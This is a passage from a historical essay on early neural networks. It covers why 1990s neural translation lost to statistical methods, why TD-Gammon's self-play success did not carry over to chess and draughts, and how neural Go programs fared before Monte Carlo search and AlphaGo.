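| Describing and changing a picture | 3,000 | 98.4% | 48.7% |

The network did much better than the finite-state translator in every comparison. With 500 training pairs, it did about as well as the finite-state translator did with 5,000. But the network took days or even weeks to train, while the finite-state translator took minutes. Training the network took so long that the researchers could test only two training set sizes for each of these tasks.

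Training with a larger vocabulary would have taken much more computation. The network had a separate input unit for each source word, and repeated the whole set for every position in its window of neighbouring words. Casañ and Castaño (1999) acknowledged in *Distributed representation of vocabularies in the RECONTRA neural translator* that large vocabularies would require too many connections. The largest network of 1997 had 80,360 connections. With the same window and hidden layer, 30,000 words in each language would have required about 63 million. Casañ and Castaño proposed representing each word as a pattern over a smaller number of shared units, and in 2005 they were still working on how to choose the patterns.

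Some evidence suggests that people had hopes for these networks, but it comes from the networks' builders. Castaño and Casacuberta (1997) called the approach "encouraging" in *A connectionist approach to machine translation*. Twenty years later, in *Traducción automática neuronal* (Casacuberta Nolla and Peris Abril, 2017), Casacuberta still remembered it as very promising at first. Outsiders had no benchmark scores to judge it by and no trend to extrapolate, so translation is the weakest example among the four false starts.

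### The method that used the text

Researchers had suggested statistical translation in the 1950s, but computers were far too weak for it, and systems of hand-written linguistic rules took over. The statistical approach returned around 1990, when a group at IBM began to estimate how likely each English word was to correspond to each French one. For *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues trained their models on nearly 1.8 million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament. These were sentences people had actually spoken, and there were about 600 times as many pairs as in the largest training set of the 1997 neural experiments.

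The phrase-based systems of the 2000s extended this from single words to short sequences. The program first uses the probabilities to align the words of each training sentence with the words of its translation. It then collects all the pairs of short sequences that fit the alignment, and counts them. If "casa blanca" occurs 100 times and corresponds to "white house" in 90 of them, that translation gets a probability of 0.9. To translate a new sentence, the program strings such pieces together in many ways and gives each candidate *x* a score:

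score(*x*) = Σ λ*ⱼ* *hⱼ*(*x*)

Each *hⱼ* is the score from one component, such as the phrase table, and the program sets the weights λ*ⱼ* by checking which values produce better translations.

Counting takes little computation, so researchers could train statistical systems on all the translated text they could find. The benefit was also predictable, because doubling the training text raised a system's BLEU score by a roughly fixed amount, as Koehn and Knowles (2017) note in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. BLEU, introduced in 2002, was the usual measure of quality. It runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. By the time neural methods returned, phrase-based systems were useful enough for professional translators to work with.

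Even the builders of the 1997 network came to favour statistical methods. Reviewing their group's systems in *Learning Finite-State Models for Machine Translation*, Casacuberta and Vidal (2007) concluded that the more statistical systems tended to do best as tasks became harder and training data scarcer.

Phrase-based translation has a weakness that neural networks can in principle fix. It counts each word and phrase separately, so examples of "cat" contribute nothing to the translation of "cats". A network that gives similar words similar vectors can apply what it learns about one to the other. It can also use the whole sentence when it chooses a word, while a phrase table contains only short sequences.

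### The crossover, 2013 to 2016

Neural networks first returned to machine translation as parts of statistical systems. In 2007 Holger Schwenk added a neural language model to a statistical translator, and Koehn credits this work with large improvements in public evaluations. Other groups were slow to follow because the networks needed so much computation, and many of these groups lacked graphics processors or the experience to use them. In 2014 Jacob Devlin and colleagues achieved another large improvement by giving a neural language model the source words as well.

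Researchers developed purely neural systems alongside these hybrids. In *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models* (2013), Kalchbrenner and Blunsom encoded the source sentence with one network and generated the translation with another. Their model matched a strong statistical system only when it chose among translations that a statistical system had already produced.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le then trained a network on 12 million sentence pairs to produce its own translations (*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, 2014). On a standard English-French test, a combination of five networks scored 34.8 BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline and 37.0 for the best system. Each network had 384 million parameters, almost 4,800 times as many as the largest network of Castaño and colleagues. If a 1997 computer needed a week to train that earlier network, it would have needed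 roughly 90 years to put the same number of sentences through one of the 2014 networks. Koehn also says the idea lay dormant for so long because it required too much computation.

A single vector turned out to be a poor way to store a long sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio solved this with a mechanism called attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2015). The encoder keeps a vector *hⱼ* for every source word in its context. Before producing output word *i*, the decoder computes a weight α*ᵢⱼ* for each of these vectors, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted sum:

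*cᵢ* = Σ α*ᵢⱼ* *hⱼ*

For example, the decoder can put most of the weight on "flight" when it produces "vuelo". Backpropagation trains the part that computes the weights together with the rest of the network. On the same English-French test, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. The phrase-based system was still well ahead at 33.3. Much of the remaining gap came from rare words, because the network's vocabulary had only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6.

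Vocabulary had also been an obstacle for the 1997 network. In 2015 and 2016, researchers solved this by splitting rare words into common fragments. A German-English system could break "choreographiertes" into "chore", "ograph" and "iertes" and translate it as "choreographed", although the whole word never occurred in its training text. In one comparison by Koehn and Knowles, a neural system using fragments correctly translated 60.1% of unseen words, compared with 53.2% for a phrase-based system of similar overall quality. Researchers also improved neural systems by machine-translating ordinary target-language text back into the source language and using the resulting pairs as extra training data.

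These additions helped neural systems nearly sweep the annual competition in 2016, and by 2017 almost all the entries were neural. In a 2016 comparison by Google, human judges rated translations from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, Google's phrase-based system scored 4.89, its neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese to English, the scores were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. The judges saw isolated and fairly simple sentences, which probably made the neural system look closer to human translators than it would have on whole documents. In 2025 and 2026, the best translations for most widely used languages come from large language models, which are neural networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of text.

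### How much text a network needs

The 1997 experiments used very little text, which raises the question of whether a modern network would have done any better with it. Koehn and Knowles largely answer that question. They trained systems on 1/1024 of an English-Spanish collection with 385.7 million English words, then doubled the share repeatedly until they used all of it. The neural systems used attention and word fragments. The phrase-based systems used the same text, and a second set of them also had a language model built from about 2 billion words of additional Spanish. All the systems translated news stories.

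| Share of the text | English words | Neural, BLEU | Phrase-based, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1024 | 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 1/16 | 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| All | 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 (30.4 with the extra Spanish text) |

The neural method overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words. Between the smallest share of the text and one sixteenth of it, each doubling added an average of 4 points to the neural score and 1.4 to the phrase-based one. A researcher who compared the two methods only on small collections would have found the neural one hopeless, even though its score was rising almost three times as fast.

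The networks trained on the least text produced fluent but wrong translations. Given the phrase "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", the network trained on the smallest share produced Spanish for something like "A coordinating body for the announcement of free determination". With 1/64 of the text, the translation had "Syrian" in place of "Republican". The network translated the phrase correctly only when trained on 1/32 of the text or more.

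The largest training set used by Castaño and colleagues had 3,000 sentence pairs, or about 45,000 English words if their published examples, at 15 words each, are typical. The crossing point is more than 300 times higher, and even the smallest training set in the 2017 experiment, with which the network scored 1.6, is eight times larger. The 1997 network succeeded with so little data because it had only 30 words to learn and a grammar that rarely allowed more than a few ways to continue a sentence. Its high accuracy therefore didn't show how well it would have translated news stories.

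A shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation, because enough English-French text to reach the crossing point existed in 1993. Even at an average of nine words per sentence, IBM's 1.8 million sentence pairs would have contained more than 15 million English words. But nobody had a computer that could train a large enough network on them.

The neural lead also depended on the kind of text. When Koehn and Knowles trained German-English systems on medical documents and tested them on legal ones, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system 10.2. A neural system trained on the Koran translated "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") as "Take heed of your own souls". Phrase-based systems were also still better on sentences longer than about 60 word fragments. Neural systems won in 2016 on the accepted test, news stories in languages with plenty of training text, but took longer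 to win elsewhere.

In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Sennrich and Zhang disputed the figure of 15 million words. They argued that earlier comparisons had used network settings suited to large collections. An untuned network trained on about 100,000 words from transcripts of talks in German and English scored close to zero. They then reduced the number of word fragments, trained on smaller batches of sentences, and made heavier use of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising its examples. The tuned network scored 16.6 and the phrase-based system 15.9.

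The two experiments used different languages and texts, so their crossing points are not strictly comparable, though tuning clearly lowered the point a great deal. The new point, 100,000 words, is only about twice the size of the largest 1997 training set. Better training methods can therefore make up for much of the missing text. But this result relied on dropout and word fragments, which came into use in neural networks only in the 2010s, and a translation with a BLEU score of 16 is still often hard to understand.

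## Why did TD-Gammon's success not carry over to chess and other board games?

By 1993 TD-Gammon played the full game of backgammon about as well as the best human players, having learned mostly from games against itself. During the 1990s researchers tried the same kind of training in chess, draughts, Othello and Go. It worked well for setting the weights in evaluation functions that people had designed, but no neural network challenged the leading chess programs until 2017. Backgammon turned out to be unusually easy to learn by self-play. Running a neural network also left less time for search, which hurt a chess program much more than a backgammon program.

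### The game and the network

Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice to move their 15 checkers along a track of 24 points and off the end. The first to remove them all wins. A player can land on a lone enemy checker, known as a blot, and send it back to the start, or hold several neighbouring points to block the way. A win before the opponent has removed any checkers is a gammon and counts double. Either player can offer to double the stakes during the game.

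Looking far ahead is impractical in backgammon. Two dice can fall in 21 different ways, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so every extra turn multiplies the number of positions by several hundred, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A backgammon program therefore depends on its evaluation function, as Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. Programmers had usually written that function by hand with the help of experts. Tesauro, who worked at IBM, had instead trained a network called Neurogammon on recorded expert games, and it won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

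TD-Gammon's network had one hidden layer and nearly 200 inputs. Most of the inputs described the points on the board, with four units per point for each player. The first unit was on when a single checker stood there, the second when there were two or more, and the third when there were exactly three. The fourth took the value (*n* − 3)/2 when the number of checkers *n* was greater than three. Five white checkers on a point therefore gave the inputs 0, 1, 0 and 1. A few other units represented checkers that had left the board or were waiting to re-enter. The network's four outputs estimated the chances that White or Black would win a normal game or a gammon, and the program picked the legal move with the best expected score.

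### Learning from the next prediction

A game of backgammon lasts 50 or 60 turns, and the result doesn't show which moves were good. Temporal-difference learning addresses this by using each prediction to correct the one before it. If a program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and then at 62% one step later, the first estimate was probably too low.

TD-Gammon used a version called TD(λ), which Richard Sutton had published in 1988. After each step it changes the weights *w* as follows:

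*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ = α (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ

*Y*ₜ is the network's prediction at step *t*, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The sum runs over all positions so far in the game. For each position *k*, ∇*Y*ₖ is the rate at which the prediction changes with each weight, which backpropagation can calculate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces *Y*ₜ₊₁.

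For simplicity, suppose the program keeps a table with a separate value for each position. The current position has a value of 0.50, the next one has 0.62, α is 0.1 and λ is 0.7. The difference is 0.12, so the current value rises by 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012, to 0.512. The value of the previous position rises by 0.7 times as much, or 0.0084, and the value of the position before that rises by about 0.0059.

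No program could store a separate value for every backgammon position, because there are more than 10^20 of them. A neural network uses the same weights to evaluate every position, so each correction also changes the values of similar positions. This lets the program estimate the value of positions it has never encountered.

### From random play to master level

Training began with random weights, so at first both sides played random moves and a game could last several thousand turns. Within a few thousand games the networks had learned to hit blots (lone checkers) and to avoid leaving their own. A weighted sum of the inputs can express both ideas. After tens of thousands of games they had learned to judge features whose value depends on the rest of the board. For example, the 7 point is useful to hold early in the game but becomes a liability once the player's other checkers have passed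 it.

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) presented his backgammon work as apparently the first use of TD(λ) on a complex problem. The best network that was given only the positions of the checkers had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. It was about as strong as Neurogammon, although Neurogammon had learned from experts.

Tesauro then gave the network Neurogammon's hand-made features as extra inputs, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. Every numbered version of TD-Gammon used them, starting with version 1.0 in late 1991. The program that played the champions was therefore only partly self-taught. The table combines Tesauro's match results with the training figures in the encyclopedia entry *TD Gammon*.

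| Version | Year | Hidden units | Training games | Look-ahead in half-moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board positions only | 1991 | 40 | 200,000 | 1 | About equal to Neurogammon |
| 1.0 | 1991 | 80 | 300,000 | 1 | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 1992 | 80 | 800,000 | 2 | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1993 | 80 | 1.5 million | 2 | Lost 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1995 | 80 | 1.5 million | 3 | An estimated 0.07 to 0.08 points per game better than version 2 |

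TD-Gammon's opponents were among the best players in the world. Version 2.1 played a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, who took the lead for good only in the last game. Forty games are too few to show which of two strong players is better, since a single gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points.

Rollouts give better evidence. In a rollout, a computer plays the game out from each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. By this measure, version 2.1 lost an average of 0.163 points per game through errors in moving the checkers, and Robertie lost 0.188. Through doubling errors, version 2.1 lost 0.013 and Robertie 0.081. Most commercial programs of the time lost well over a point per game to top players.

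TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about 30 years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by leaving a checker exposed on a valuable point. The program's analysis in 1992 favoured a different move, and by 1995 the old one had almost disappeared from tournaments. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), at least two more neural programs, by other programmers, also appeared to play better than any human.

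In 1995, Tesauro thought that temporal-difference methods might be much more powerful than people had suspected, and that a network trained with them could complement the search of chess programs. He mentioned encouraging early results in chess, Go and Othello. In Othello, Jean-François Isabelle's network had convincingly beaten a fairly strong conventional program.

### NeuroChess

Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess was the most elaborate early attempt in chess. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but moving one chess piece by one square can turn a win into a loss. For this reason, as Thrun explains in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, the program's input was 175 hand-designed features from Hans Berliner rather than the bare board. Berliner had also written BKG, probably the best backgammon program before Tesauro's.

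Thrun expected training to be slow. In a knight fork, for example, a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and the opponent loses the queen. A network that learns only from the results of games needs many examples of forks to learn that the queen's position mattered and the number of weak pawns did not.

NeuroChess had a second network to speed this up. This "chess model" *M* learned from 120,000 expert games to predict the features of a position two half-moves later, where a half-move is a move by one side. The main network *V* learned to match its own evaluation of that later position, multiplied by γ = 0.98. The chain rule then gives an estimate of how the target should change with each feature of the present position *s*ₜ:

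slope at *s*ₜ ≈ γ × (∂*V*/∂*s*ₜ₊₂) × (∂*M*/∂*s*ₜ)

The last factor measures how each feature of the current position affects the position two half-moves later. In a fork, the queen's location has a large effect and the weak pawns have almost none. Training fitted the network to these slopes as well as to the values, so a single example of a fork gave it more information.

Thrun also had to change the training rule. If a network scores every position as 0, its prediction for each position matches the next one until the game ends, so it makes only one error per game. To keep the network from learning to do this, Thrun made the adjustment for final positions 20 times larger. Learning also failed completely when the discount factor γ was 1.

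NeuroChess's opponent was GNU-Chess, a free program that researchers often used as a benchmark. Both programs used the same search code. When both searched two half-moves ahead, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games, or 13%. Without the chess model, it won 239. When GNU-Chess searched four half-moves ahead and NeuroChess still searched two, NeuroChess won only 11 games, or 0.5%.

These are running totals over training, and 101 of the 316 wins came in the last 400 games, so NeuroChess was winning about a quarter of its games by the end and still improving. An experiment took two days to two weeks on up to 20 workstations.

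NeuroChess played openings very poorly and often brought its queen to the middle of the board within a few moves. Each training game began with moves from a grandmaster game and continued with self-play. Grandmasters move the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so a central queen is correlated with winning in their games, and the network learned to favour a central queen as if it caused the wins. More self-play removed the error but made training much slower.

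Other chess programmers had the same difficulty. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning* quotes Bas Hamstra, whose program kept raising the value of mobility to ridiculous levels. Losing a piece leaves a player with fewer moves and usually leads to defeat, so low mobility is correlated with losing even when it isn't the cause.

### KnightCap and Chinook

Temporal-difference learning did much better in chess without a neural network. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver used it to train KnightCap, a program that evaluated positions with a weighted sum of hand-written features (*Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, 2000).

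Baxter and colleagues first had to adapt TD-Gammon's training method to deep search. The method compared the value of the position on the board with the value of the next one, but a chess program scores a position by evaluating the end of the line of play it expects. They therefore adjusted the weights so that the evaluations of these end positions agreed from one move to the next, and called the new method TDLeaf. Arthur Samuel had solved the same problem for his draughts program in the 1950s, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki, his solution had apparently been forgotten.

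KnightCap started with sensible values for the pieces and zero for everything else. It played on a public internet server against people and other programs, and its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, the level of a human master, in 308 games over three days. Further experiments showed that this improvement depended heavily on the conditions.

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| TDLeaf, online opponents, sensible piece values | 1650 to 2150 in 308 games |
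| The same, but ordinary temporal differences between positions on the board | Gain of 200 points in 300 games |
| The same as the first row, but every weight starting at the value of a pawn | 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games |
| The same as the first row, but 600 games of self-play | Scored 11% against the version trained online |

Online play had two advantages. People on the server preferred opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap faced stronger players as it improved. They also steered games into positions it misjudged, which it might never have reached on its own. To avoid learning to rely on its opponents' mistakes, the program ignored any improvement in its prospects unless it had expected the opponent's move.

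Learned weights made KnightCap perhaps 50 to 100 rating points stronger than hand-chosen ones did. A later version with 5,872 weights easily beat Crafty, the best free chess program, when Crafty was limited to KnightCap's search depth. But KnightCap used an elaborate evaluation and ran about 10 times slower than Crafty and 6,000 times slower than Deep Blue. Baxter and colleagues admitted that faster programs, which searched more deeply, routinely beat it decisively.

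Learning gave a similar result in draughts, at a higher level of play. The developers of Chinook, the man-machine world champion, had tuned its weights by hand over five years, and many game programmers doubted that learning could do as well. Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001), in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*, found that learned weights could compete with the hand-tuned ones.

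The learning rule therefore did carry over to other games, where it replaced the tedious work of choosing weights. People still chose the features, and the programs still relied on search. As in speech recognition, adding a technique from a rival made the established approach harder to beat.

### What backgammon made easy

In backgammon, the dice make every game of self-play different. A chess program without randomness tends to play nearly the same game against itself repeatedly, and it may learn a bad strategy that works only in those games. Don Beal and Martin Smith got around this problem by adding some random moves to a chess program's self-play, and the program learned sensible piece values in about 2,000 games. KnightCap's weak result after 600 games is poor evidence against self-play in general, and AlphaZero later learned chess entirely through self-play.

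Even random play in backgammon eventually produces a winner, because the game has no draws and a checker moves backwards only when an opponent hits it. Random play in chess mostly leads to draws, which give an untrained program little to learn from.

The value of a backgammon position changes gradually, because the dice average out the consequences of small differences. Tesauro noticed that this made the network's errors much less harmful. TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is more than the gap between a good move and a mediocre one. But the positions it compared were very similar, so its estimates were all off by about the same amount. If two moves are worth 0.20 and 0.17, and the network overrates both by 0.10, it still picks the right one. In chess, two positions that look almost identical can differ in value by a queen, so there is no reason to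 expect the errors to cancel.

A simple weighted sum of checkers on points plays backgammon better than a typical human beginner, and this gave TD-Gammon's network a good base for learning subtler ideas. Tesauro guessed in 1995 that chess and Go would lack such a base, because the value of a piece on a given square depends more on the pieces around it than in backgammon.

Finally, TD-Gammon could play games quickly because it searched so little. TD-Gammon 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games, more than 600 times as many as NeuroChess's 2,400. Thrun expected that excellent chess would take far more training. His results therefore show that a chess network could not learn enough in two weeks on 1995 computers, but they are weak evidence about how good it could eventually become.

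### Was it the algorithm or the game?

If backgammon is this forgiving, a much cruder method might have worked as well. Pollack and Blair tested this by training a network similar in design to Tesauro's, but without temporal differences or backpropagation. In 1996 they concluded that Tesauro's learning method had been "non-essential" to his success.

They used hill-climbing, starting with a champion network whose weights were all zero. In each round, the program made a challenger by adding small random numbers to the champion's weights. The two networks then played a few games in pairs, with the same dice but the order of play reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. In later rounds, the challenger had to win five games out of six, then seven out of eight.

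After 100,000 rounds, Pollack and Blair's champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best player won about 45%. Tesauro had never tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, but Pollack and Blair believed their own networks were about as strong as his.

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) attributed the success to the way a game of backgammon unfolds. They thought dice alone were not enough, since Monopoly also has dice, but a player who gets ahead early tends to get further ahead. They sampled positions from their network's games and played each one out 200 times. As long as the two sides could still hit each other's pieces, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. Almost every move could therefore still affect the result, so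 the network had something to learn from it. In many other games, an early blunder leaves a player with no realistic chance of winning, and the player learns nothing from the rest of the game.

They also argued that self-play can stall when a program finds an easy way to avoid losing to itself, such as always playing for a draw. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice stop either side from limiting the game to a few familiar positions.

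By 1998 Pollack and Blair had softened their conclusion, granting that temporal-difference learning provided "some advantage". Tesauro (1998) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, which finally tested the 1992 networks against Pubeval, with 10,000 games for each.

| Training method | Hidden units | Wins against Pubeval |
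|---|---|---|
| Temporal differences | 10 | 50.7% |
| Temporal differences | 20 | 55.7% |
| Temporal differences | 40 | 60.2% |
| Hill-climbing, Pollack and Blair | 20 | 40% to 45% |
| Hill-climbing, Tesauro's replication | 20 | 41% at best |

Over 10,000 games, luck accounts for about half a percentage point either way, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two methods. Tesauro estimated that one percentage point against Pubeval corresponds to about 35 points on the rating scale for human players. By that estimate, the networks with 20 hidden units were 400 to 550 points apart, at least the distance between an average player and a world-class one.

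Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear solution. Pubeval is a weighted sum of the board inputs, with a separate set of weights for the final race. A network with hidden units can represent any such sum as well as more complex functions, so a network that loses to Pubeval has probably made no real use of its hidden units. In Tesauro's replication, the weights were still very small when progress stopped. A network with small weights behaves like a weighted sum because the squashing curve is almost a straight line near zero.

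This refutes the claim that the two methods were equally good, but not Pollack and Blair's weaker claim that backgammon is unusually easy to learn. Random changes to nearly 4,000 weights, starting from nothing and without expert help, produced a player that won two games in five against a decent program. Thrun's chess network, which used hand-made features and 120,000 expert games, did worse against GNU-Chess. *GP-Gammon* (2005) also reached a good level at backgammon without temporal differences, by evolving small computer programs instead of network weights. The best one won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval.

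Pollack and Blair recommended comparing any successful learning system with the weakest possible algorithm on the same task, to find out how much of the success is due to the task. Their own experiment suggests that backgammon itself accounted for most of TD-Gammon's climb from random play to competence, and the learning method for much of its improvement beyond that. Anyone in 1995 who expected TD-Gammon's success to carry over to chess was assuming that the algorithm would work without that help from the game.

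### What a slow evaluation cost

Slow evaluation would have held back even a well-trained chess network. Thrun reported that a large network took about 100 times as long to evaluate a position as an optimised weighted sum like that of GNU-Chess. NeuroChess spent most of its time on these evaluations.

A chess position offers about 35 moves, and with good move ordering, alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of lines to roughly the square root of the total, so each extra half-move takes about six times as long to search. A program that is 100 times faster can therefore look about 2.6 half-moves further ahead, since 6 to the power 2.6 is about 100. A similar difference in depth mattered greatly in the NeuroChess results, where giving GNU-Chess two extra half-moves cut the network's wins from 316 to 11.

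In backgammon each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 420, so a program that is 100 times faster can search only three quarters of a half-move deeper. A rival with a fast, hand-written evaluation could therefore gain little from its speed. Deeper search still helped TD-Gammon, but its network judged positions well enough to compete without much search. Baxter and colleagues add that people probably cannot look far ahead in backgammon either, so TD-Gammon's human opponents were also searching shallowly. Chess networks had to beat machines that searched deeply.

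TD-Gammon's mistakes fit this account. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's ten best players, thought its judgement in complicated positions was far better than his own. Its weaknesses were in technical positions, where a person could find a better move by calculation. Woolsey thought chess computers were the opposite, superb at calculation and weak in vague positions.

Faster computers alone would not have closed the gap in chess, because hand-built programs also ran faster and used the extra speed to search deeper. A neural evaluation had to become either much better or much faster to compute. Thrun hoped for special neural network chips, and AlphaZero took roughly that approach in 2017.

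### Efficiently updated networks

The solution that needed less computing power came from shogi, or Japanese chess. In 2018 Yu Nasu designed a network that could run quickly on an ordinary processor, and programmers later adapted it to the chess engine Stockfish. The design is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

Stockfish's first neural network had an input for every combination of a king's square, the type and colour of a piece other than a king, and that piece's square. This makes 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs, of which at most 30 are on at any time. The first layer had 256 units for each of the two kings, and the program kept a running total for each of these 512 units as it searched. An ordinary move takes one piece off a square and puts it on another, so one input switches off and one switches on. The program subtracts one set of weights from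 the totals and adds another, which takes about 1,000 operations, compared with about 15,000 to recompute the totals from scratch. It has to recompute a king's half of the layer only when that king moves.

The remaining three layers were small, with 32, 32 and 1 units. They needed about 17,000 multiplications per position, but these used small whole numbers, and a modern processor can do dozens of such multiplications at once.

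Thrun's largest evaluation network needed about 14,000 multiplications per position, nearly the same amount of arithmetic as the Stockfish network. But it had only about 14,000 weights, while the Stockfish network had more than 10 million. Few of the Stockfish network's inputs are on at once and few change with each move, so the program could store far more learned detail and use only a small part of it at a time. It also didn't need hand-designed features such as Berliner's.

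The first networks learned to predict the scores Stockfish produced when it searched millions of positions to a moderate depth with its hand-built evaluation, whereas TD-Gammon had learned from the results of self-play alone. The hand-built evaluation thus supplied the training labels for the networks that replaced it, much as Gaussian recognisers had done for the speech networks. The method resembled TDLeaf, which also trained a quick evaluation to match the result of a deeper search.

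Stockfish examined fewer positions per second with the network, but its evaluations were now accurate enough to outweigh the loss of speed. This version gained more than 80 Elo points in August 2020. It kept the alpha-beta search, so the learned method replaced only the evaluation function, as Tesauro's had in backgammon 29 years earlier. The other leading chess engines now use neural evaluations too. Leela Chess Zero, long Stockfish's main rival, follows AlphaZero's design, using a much larger network and examining far fewer positions per second than Stockfish.

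## Why did neural networks fail at Go until the 2010s?

Go looked like a better opportunity for neural networks than chess, because nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for it by hand. In 1993 a network with fewer than 500 weights beat a commercial Go program on a small board. But in 2006 and 2007 a search method based on random play overtook the hand-written programs. Neural networks took the lead only with AlphaGo, which the AI company DeepMind announced in January 2016.

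### Why chess methods did not work

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Beginners and programmers often use a 9 × 9 board.

The full game of Go is much larger than chess. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and about 300 turns per game, compared with 57. Even with alpha-beta pruning at its best, searching each extra half-move would multiply the work by about 14, compared with about six in chess.

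The main obstacle was the lack of a good evaluation function, not the size of the board. A 9 × 9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn. Yet chess methods could not produce a program stronger than experienced players there either, as Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006). A chess program can roughly judge who is ahead by counting pieces, provided it stops its search at a quiet position. In Go, the number of stones is a poor guide, and most positions are unsettled even when neither side can capture anything. A stone can also decide a fight that starts a hundred moves later.

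Programmers wrote large collections of patterns and rules by hand. Amateur ranks in Go run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and each rank is worth about one extra stone at the start of the game. After decades of work, the best hand-written programs had reached about 6 kyu.

### The 1993 network

In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski began by copying TD-Gammon. They trained an ordinary network with 40 hidden units to predict the final margin on a 9 × 9 board, using temporal differences and self-play. Go has no dice, so they made the program choose its moves partly at random. The network needed 659,000 games to play slightly better than Wally, a weak free program.

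An ordinary network has separate weights for each point on the board, so it has to learn the same pattern again for every part of the board. Schraudolph and colleagues replaced these weights with convolutions. A convolution applies one small grid of weights, called a filter, at every point and produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Because the whole board shares the same weights, every game provides examples of the pattern from many places.

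They also gave the network more to learn from. Most stones stay on the board until the end, so a finished game shows who owns each point as well as who won. The new network had 81 outputs, each predicting who would own one point. Black stones had the value +1 and white stones −1, and the network's structure guaranteed that swapping the colours would reverse the sign of its outputs.

With this design, a network of fewer than 500 weights surpassed Wally after 3,000 games of self-play. Before, this had taken over 200 times as many games. Practice against other programs worked even better. The best network played about 2,000 games against a version of Wally that made some random moves, then 1,000 against The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program that it reliably beat by the end.

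The network beat the commercial program Many Faces of Go when that program was set to level 2 or 3 out of 20. *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, 2001) reports that this setting practically switched off the program's look-ahead. The researchers considered this a fair test of evaluation because their own program looked only one move ahead. The win shows that the network judged positions better than the weakened program did, but not that it could beat Many Faces at full strength. The network was also weaker after the opening, when exact calculation matters more, and it could not work out which distant stones supported each other.

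Schraudolph and colleagues never properly tested the method on the full 19 × 19 board. The weights from the small board were a usable starting point, but the team lacked the computing power to continue training at full size. *Nici Schraudolph’s go networks*, a review page last updated in 2000, adds that the networks were too slow for full-size Go and that the project stopped for lack of time.

### NeuroGo

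Markus Enzenberger's NeuroGo, from 1996, also learned by temporal differences and self-play, but had more expert knowledge built in. Its network predicted territory, connections between stones, and eyes (enclosed empty points that protect a group from capture). A separate routine passed information between loosely connected groups, which the 1993 network could not do. On the 9 × 9 board, NeuroGo with an alpha-beta search played as well as GNU Go, a widely used free program with hand-written knowledge. On the full board it reached only about 13 kyu, according to *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014).

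*Temporal-difference search in computer Go* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012) gives approximate ratings for the strongest programs of each type on a public 9 × 9 server.

| Type of program | Examples | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict expert moves | Magog | 1700 |
| Hand-written patterns with alpha-beta search | GNU Go, Many Faces | 1800 |
| Neural networks trained by temporal differences | NeuroGo, Honte | 1850 |
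| Monte Carlo tree search | Zen, Fuego, MoGo | Over 2600 |

On the small board, neural networks had matched the hand-written programs and were perhaps slightly ahead. A rating lead of 50 points corresponds to an expected score of 57%. But the networks also relied on a lot of hand-made Go knowledge, and the programs they had matched were weak. A program rated 1850 would win about one game in 76 against a program rated 2600.

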